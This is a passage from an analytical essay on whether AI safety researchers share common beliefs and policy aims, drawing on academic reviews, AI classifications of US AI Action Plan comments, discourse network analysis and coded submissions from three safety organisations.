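Some of Ahmed's own observations show that people can associate with a community without sharing its beliefs. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that people wearing effective altruism merchandise would tell her they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. Some computer science professors took money from the FTX Future Fund as they would any other grant, without looking into the ideas behind it. The researchers also started with the grants of one funder with strong ties to effective altruism,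 which made them more likely to find a close-knit group.

Close reading can reveal things that surveys and classifiers would miss. For example, a doctoral student working on AI safety wrote a post on the Effective Altruism Forum criticising the community's views on practical questions. To stop readers from dismissing the criticism as an outsider's mistake, the student first explained that most of their recent friends were effective altruists, that they gave AI more than a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that they thought highly of Ord, MacAskill, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The student evidently expected readers to share these beliefs, but also thought someone could hold them and still disagree with the community about a lot.

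Members of the community have said little about whether Ahmed and colleagues are right, at least on LessWrong. When someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction there, the post received three comments, none of which discussed the paper's main claim. One reader complained that the text was hard to read and didn't make its main point clear.

Navaie engages more with the substance and proposes that researchers document their work publicly so that outsiders can challenge it. This would reduce the danger of a monoculture, but it wouldn't show how much researchers currently agree. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing the study, told Hendrix that reviewers at other venues had criticised some of the issue's papers for generalising too much about people. Metcalf thought the criticism was unfair, but it is a reasonable concern about any claim that a whole field shares an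 outlook, especially when Summit attendees' risk estimates varied widely.

### Existential risk in academic journals

The peer-reviewed literature looks much less unified than the community Ahmed and colleagues describe. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024 for English-language work on existential risk from AI. They found 233 publications, removed 45 duplicates, and kept the 81 that focused on the subject. At least two of the three researchers read each paper, using a shared coding sheet.

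They concluded that the discourse was fragmented and that authors often made bold claims without much support. Definitions of AI also differed. Some compared machines with humans, using the Turing test or performance in complex games. Others defined dangerous AI by consciousness or sentience, and one expected AI to develop motivations once it became aware of its own mortality. These authors have different causal beliefs from someone who worries about instrumental convergence, since a system could resist shutdown without being conscious.

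Both studies could be right because they cover different people. Bareis and colleagues chose papers by subject, so some authors may not be AI safety researchers, and they excluded the forums and blogs where many AI safety researchers write. Their sample also omits many critics of the existential-risk debate, who seem to publish outside the two databases, according to *AI going rogue?* (2026), a summary from Bareis's institute, Human-IST at the University of Fribourg.

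Having two people read each paper makes careless errors less likely, but doesn't protect against a shared bias. Bareis and colleagues think attention to speculative catastrophes distracts regulators from present harms, and readers with that view may be quicker to judge a claim unsupported. An AI safety researcher could check for this bias by coding the same 81 papers without seeing the original results.

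## Analysis of policy submissions

Governments often ask for written advice before they make policy, and many AI safety organisations send it. Their submissions are directly relevant to the last of Haas's four criteria, a common policy aim, because a submission, unlike a forum post, has to state what its authors want a government to do.

An organisation chooses the public position it takes in a policy submission, and the person who writes it may not be a researcher. For example, Jason Van Beek, who wrote the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), is the institute's chief government affairs officer and advised John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, for 20 years.

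The mix of respondents also varies between consultations. Individuals made up 36 per cent of respondents to an Australian consultation on AI, according to *Lost in Translation* (2025), and 83 per cent of respondents to a Canadian one, according to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*. *Lost in Translation* compares three countries and attributes such differences partly to how each government designed and publicised its consultation.

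### The comments on the US AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the US government asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan, which was meant to sustain American "dominance" in AI. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, analysed all 10,068 published comments. They had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, give each comment up to two of six "worldviews":

- Accelerationists want fast development and little regulation.
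- Responsible AI Advocates emphasise fairness, accountability and transparency.
- Open AI Innovators support open-source models and shared data.
- Safety Advocates want to minimise long-term and catastrophic risks.
- Public Interest AI covers people who put rights, welfare and inclusion first.
- National Security Hawks see AI as a strategic asset in competition between countries.

The model also flagged 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Of the remaining 9,583, 16 came from Big Tech companies and 249 from smaller technology companies and venture capital firms. The other 9,318 were classed as Civil Society, which included private individuals, charities and universities but also JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. This group also included AI safety organisations, but Carvão and colleagues did not report on them separately.

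The main conclusion was that industry and civil society want different things. Companies mostly asked for American leadership and light regulation, though they disagreed about open-source models and how much oversight is appropriate. Civil society groups asked for accountability and legal protection. Few companies argued for safety, and Anthropic was the main exception.

Comparing types of organisation can hide agreement between them. Lake's (2026) master's thesis on the European Union's 2020 AI consultation, *What Survives Legalisation?*, grouped respondents by the beliefs in their submissions. The resulting coalitions cut across industry, civil society and public authorities.

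The six worldviews are also too broad to show whether people share a policy aim. Someone who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and someone who wants companies to test their models before release could both be Safety Advocates. People who want AI stopped fit the scheme badly. One comment was discarded even though it expressed a policy aim, that AI "has no place in the future of America". Another 463 comments had no valid second label, and Carvão and colleagues describe these as deeply sceptical of AI, with some calling for a halt.

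### Whether the labels are right

Before the full analysis, Carvão and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with GPT-4 Turbo's. The two models agreed on about 99 per cent of organisation types and 85 per cent of worldviews. The researchers chose Gemini because it was cheaper, then added rules to the prompt to reduce errors. The 85 per cent figure therefore seems to come from an earlier version of the prompt.

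Agreement between models doesn't establish accuracy. Gemini could have been right every time, with GPT-4 Turbo making all the mistakes. Or both models could have misread the same phrases in the same way and given thousands of comments the same wrong label.

It is also unclear what counted as agreement. Two models that each picked two of the six labels at random would share at least one label 60 per cent of the time, but both labels only 7 per cent of the time. An agreement rate of 85 per cent would be impressive if both labels had to match, and much less so if one was enough.

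Some of the instructions probably made errors more likely. The prompt listed "containment" as a typical phrase for both Safety Advocates and National Security Hawks. To a safety researcher, containment usually means stopping an AI system from escaping its overseers' control, while in foreign policy it means limiting a rival country's power. The researchers told the model to consider why an author used a word and not to rely on key phrases alone. But they also told it to choose National Security Hawk for comments that emphasised American leadership in international competition, including those framed around export controls. An organisation that wanted export controls because it feared losing control of AI could easily get the wrong primary label.

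The paper's account of Safety Advocates raises similar doubts. It quotes only two organisations, Anthropic and Intel. Anthropic wanted the government to test powerful models for national security risks. The quoted passages from Intel recommend secure hardware, tools for tracing components through the supply chain, and a method of training models that keeps data private. None of Intel's recommendations is about catastrophic risk, which is central to the researchers' definition. If Intel's submission qualifies it as a Safety Advocate, the label doesn't identify a group with a shared concern about advanced AI.

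Carvão and colleagues corrected a few errors by hand, such as a Microsoft engineer's personal comment that the model had attributed to Microsoft. A better check would be for two people to label a few hundred randomly chosen comments without seeing the model's answers. Safety organisations would need a larger sample of their own, because a random sample would include so few of them.

In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) analysed the same consultation using topic models, so they didn't have to choose worldviews in advance. Individuals were strongly concerned about AI's effects on life, while other respondents were more concerned with its development. This difference suggests that Carvão and colleagues' Civil Society category combines people with quite different priorities. The final Action Plan mainly reflected the private sector's topics.

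Topic models avoid the problem of poorly defined labels but, like the classifier in the LessWrong study, they identify an author's subject, not their position.

### Discourse network analysis

Discourse network analysis deals with this problem by recording positions on specific claims. In *Discourse Network Analysis*, Leifeld (2017) explains that a coder notes who made each statement, when they made it, which claim it concerns, and whether the speaker supports or rejects that claim. Analysts then link actors who take the same positions. Leifeld lists Haas's epistemic communities among the theories about groups with similar beliefs that these networks could help to study.

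Suppose four organisations respond to a consultation. A plus means the organisation supports a claim, a minus means it rejects the claim, and a zero means it doesn't mention the claim.

| Claim | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should need a licence to train the most capable models | + | + | + | − |
| Governments should ban superintelligence | + | + | − | − |
| Governments should restrict exports of AI chips | + | 0 | + | + |

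For each pair, we count the claims on which the two take the same position and subtract the number on which they take opposite positions. We leave out any claim that one or both don't address.

| Pair | Same position | Opposite positions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash–Birch | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Ash–Cedar | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Cedar–Elm | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Birch–Cedar | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ash–Elm | 1 | 2 | −1 |
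| Birch–Elm | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If we draw a link for every positive score, the network is a chain:

Birch – Ash – Cedar – Elm

All four organisations are connected, although Birch and Elm disagree about everything they both discuss. If we draw only links of +2 or more, Ash and Birch form a pair and the other two are isolated. Leifeld says there is no rule of thumb for setting this threshold, so inferring the number of coalitions from a single picture is risky.

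Without the subtraction, Ash would have the same score with Birch as with Cedar, because it shares two positions with each, even though it disagrees with Cedar about the ban. Recording positions matters even more, because if we counted only the claims that both organisations discuss, Birch would score 2 with both Ash, its closest ally, and Elm, its strongest opponent.

Organisations that comment on many claims will share more positions with others simply because they say more. Leifeld's simplest correction divides the number of positions two organisations share by the average number of claims they discuss. Ash and Birch score 2/2.5 = 0.8, while Ash and Cedar score 2/3 = 0.67.

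The method has worked well for debates with many statements over a long period. Leifeld used it to study 7,249 newspaper statements by 246 organisations about German pensions between 1993 and 2001. One dominant coalition gave way to two opposing ones, and some organisations changed sides before the government partly privatised the system. *Policy Debates and Discourse Network Analysis* (Leifeld, 2020) describes a study of water pollution policy that found similar coalitions whether researchers used public statements or relationships between organisations. This is some evidence that public positions reflect real alliances.

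### The German debate on AI

In *Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem*, Lemke, Trein and Varone applied discourse network analysis to AI policy in Germany. They coded 6,421 statements from 2017 to 2019, of which 3,762 came from a government consultation, 2,081 from parliament and 578 from two newspapers. For each statement, they recorded the speaker's organisation and the policy issue the speaker connected with AI, such as health, education or civil rights.

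The researchers found a fragmented debate. In the newspapers, the health and transport ministries each discussed AI in relation to their own field. In the consultation, companies, business groups and scientists mostly connected AI with technology and commerce, while citizens' groups tended to focus on other issues.

Lemke and colleagues recorded which issues people raised, not whether they supported or rejected any particular policy, so their networks show only who paid attention to the same issues. They report no strong opposition between business and citizens' groups, but this kind of network couldn't have revealed it. A company that wants AI to replace workers and a campaign group that wants to prevent this would both be linked to labour policy.

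The study also shows how much the setting affects what people discuss. The issues raised in the consultation closely matched those in the government's AI strategy (a correlation of 0.9), while those raised in parliament matched it much less closely (0.51). The government may have listened to the people it consulted, or they may have discussed those issues because it had asked them to comment on parts of the strategy.

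The data are too old to describe current opinion, and Lemke and colleagues did not look at AI safety organisations as a group. The study is mainly useful as a warning that a discourse network can be large and carefully coded without measuring agreement.

Coding thousands of statements by hand is also slow. In *Automated extraction of discourse networks from large volumes of media data*, Angst, Müller and Walker (2025) used language models to detect positions in 12 years of newspaper coverage of transport in Zürich. Their results matched hand-coded data better when they combined statements over longer periods. Organisations repeat their positions and seldom change them, so random errors tend to cancel out.

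A consultation provides much less repetition. The US government accepted one submission of up to 15 pages per organisation, so a single misread passage could change an organisation's place in the network. Repetition can't correct a consistent bias, such as a rule that classifies everyone who supports export controls as a hawk.

### Coding three AI safety organisations

No study seems to have analysed the submissions of AI safety organisations as a separate group. But many of these organisations have published their 2025 submissions to the US government, which can be used to show how the coding would work. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, set out its proposals in *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the group that organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, summarised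 its proposals in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*.

The table codes these two and the Future of Life Institute by their main recommendations. The last column is based on the Action Fund's summary, so a zero there may only mean that the summary omits that recommendation.

| Claim | Future of Life Institute | ControlAI | Center for AI Safety Action Fund |
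|---|---|---|---|
| The government should use licences to control AI chips or computing power | + | + | + |
| The government should prohibit, at least for now, AI that could escape human control | + | + | 0 |
| The government should restrict exports of AI technology | + | 0 | + |
| The US should seek an international agreement on AI risks | 0 | + | 0 |
| The US should try to stay ahead in the race for more powerful AI | ? | − | + |

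If we leave out the question mark, the Future of Life Institute has a net score of +2 with each of the others. ControlAI and the Action Fund score 0 with each other, because they agree about licences and disagree about the race.

ControlAI thinks that the United States can safely develop specialised AI, for example for cancer research, but that building AGI would endanger everyone. The Action Fund wants the country to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology". It also wants the country to deter rivals from dangerous AI projects, partly by developing offensive cyber capabilities, whereas ControlAI hopes for a deal that includes China.

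The Future of Life Institute's cell has a question mark because the institute asked for a moratorium on systems that might escape control but also wrote about "maintaining global dominance". A coder who relied on the second phrase would enter a plus. The institute's score would then rise to +3 with the Action Fund and fall to +1 with ControlAI, making the Action Fund look like its closer ally. A coder who thought the moratorium ruled out a race would enter a minus, which would reverse the two scores and make ControlAI look like the closer ally.

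The only claim that all three support, on licensing, is also the vaguest. ControlAI wants licences for training very large models, running large data centres and building applications. The Future of Life Institute wants large clusters of advanced chips to stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. The Action Fund wants licences for chips that are subject to export controls. If we coded these as separate claims, no row would be unanimous. More detailed coding would also separate the positions on exports, because the institute is mainly concerned with AI models and the Action Fund with chips. Both would still agree that chips should be able to detect or verify their location.

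ControlAI and the Action Fund both wanted to keep the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up in 2023. A coder who recorded only this shared position would miss most of what they disagreed about. ControlAI wanted to turn the institute into an independent regulator that could license developers, while the Action Fund suggested that it might concentrate on enforcing export controls.

These three submissions can't show how much the field agrees, since other organisations might be closer together or further apart. A proper study would cover many more organisations and, like a fair survey, choose its claims in advance. Researchers could also look up the labels Gemini gave each organisation, because Carvão and colleagues published their data. Under their rule about international competition, the Action Fund would probably count as a National Security Hawk first and a Safety Advocate second,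 if at all.

### Strategic wording

People write policy submissions to persuade a particular reader. *Request for Information for a New US AI Action Plan* (2025), a forum post about the consultation, suggested presenting safety concerns in ways that would appeal to the Trump administration, which cared about American leadership and competitiveness.

The first heading in the Future of Life Institute's recommendations is about protecting the presidency from an out-of-control AI, and a later section proposes a role for the White House Faith Office. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, began its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) by strongly agreeing with the White House about American leadership, before warning that current AI is insecure and unreliable. Its main request, according to *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025), was compulsory third-party audits.

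The reasons given in a submission are weaker evidence of belief than the requests. The Future of Life Institute had already called for a pause in 2023, when Joe Biden was president, so its support for some kind of moratorium is probably sincere. Its emphasis on the presidency may reflect the document's expected readers more than the institute's own beliefs.

Some organisations deliberately argue for policies without relying on their own reasons for supporting them. MIRI says in its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that AI poses existential risks, but that its recommendations would improve American policy whatever one thinks of the chance of extinction. If another organisation endorsed the same recommendations, we therefore couldn't infer that it shared MIRI's causal beliefs.

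ControlAI was much blunter and wrote that if companies build such systems "we will all be dead". But it also described an international agreement as potentially the biggest deal in history, framing that seems meant to appeal to a president who is proud of his dealmaking.

Requests can be strategic too. An organisation that wants all work on superintelligence to stop might ask only for reporting requirements because it thinks nothing stronger has a chance of being adopted. Lake found that proposals about oversight and regulatory design persisted more visibly in the EU's AI Act than broad statements of values did. Organisations that expect this will write about practical measures and say little about their values, so submissions are a poor source on the normative beliefs Haas describes.

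Companies may also take different positions with different audiences. In *The White House AI Action Plan*, Brakel (2025) argued that lobbying by companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind was inconsistent with their public statements about safety. For example, he said that companies portrayed regulation as surrender to China. As the Future of Life Institute's policy director, Brakel opposes these companies in many policy debates, but researchers could test his claim by coding each company's submissions and public statements separately.

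### Submissions that are not independent

Two submissions can agree because the same people helped to write them. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI companies, draws on its member firms' expertise (*FMF Response*, 2025). If those firms also sent their own submissions, a network could show a tight cluster of organisations that had partly agreed their positions beforehand. In *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy offered to help other people with their comments, and anyone who accepted might have ended up with similar wording.

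The government's editing makes coordinated submissions harder to detect. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the official page for the consultation, says that officials removed duplicate submissions. If a hundred people sent the same letter, the published data might contain one copy, but if each person changed a few words, all hundred letters could still be there. Analysts can search for long passages that appear in several comments, but this won't find positions that organisations agreed in a meeting and then wrote up separately.

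Funding can produce agreement without any shared drafting. The Future of Life Institute told the government that Elon Musk had paid for its first research grants and was still an external adviser. It also cited him as a prominent person who had called for caution about advanced AI, so his support for the institute's position wasn't independent evidence. Suppose ten organisations ask for a moratorium, and one donor is the main funder of six. The donor may have changed their positions, or may have chosen them because they already agreed. In either case, counting those six as one would leave five independent voices, and analysts could report both totals.

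### Silence on questions that nobody asked

Consultations also influence which beliefs organisations mention. The US government invited comments on topics including chips, energy, open-source models, cybersecurity and export controls. Its list did not include the probability of a catastrophe or whether AI development should slow down. ControlAI addressed such questions anyway. Other organisations may have agreed with ControlAI but used their 15 pages for subjects the government had raised.

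In a discourse network, this silence can make allies look unconnected. If the Action Fund privately favours a ban on uncontrollable AI but didn't ask for one, the network omits a link with ControlAI that an honest answer to a questionnaire would have revealed. Silence can also hide conflict if organisations avoid subjects on which they expect to disagree with their partners.

Researchers could avoid this problem by sending every organisation the same list of claims and asking whether it supports or rejects each one, as Karimo and colleagues did for climate policy. The answers would still be official positions. Finding out whether an organisation's researchers share them would require an anonymous staff survey using the same list.
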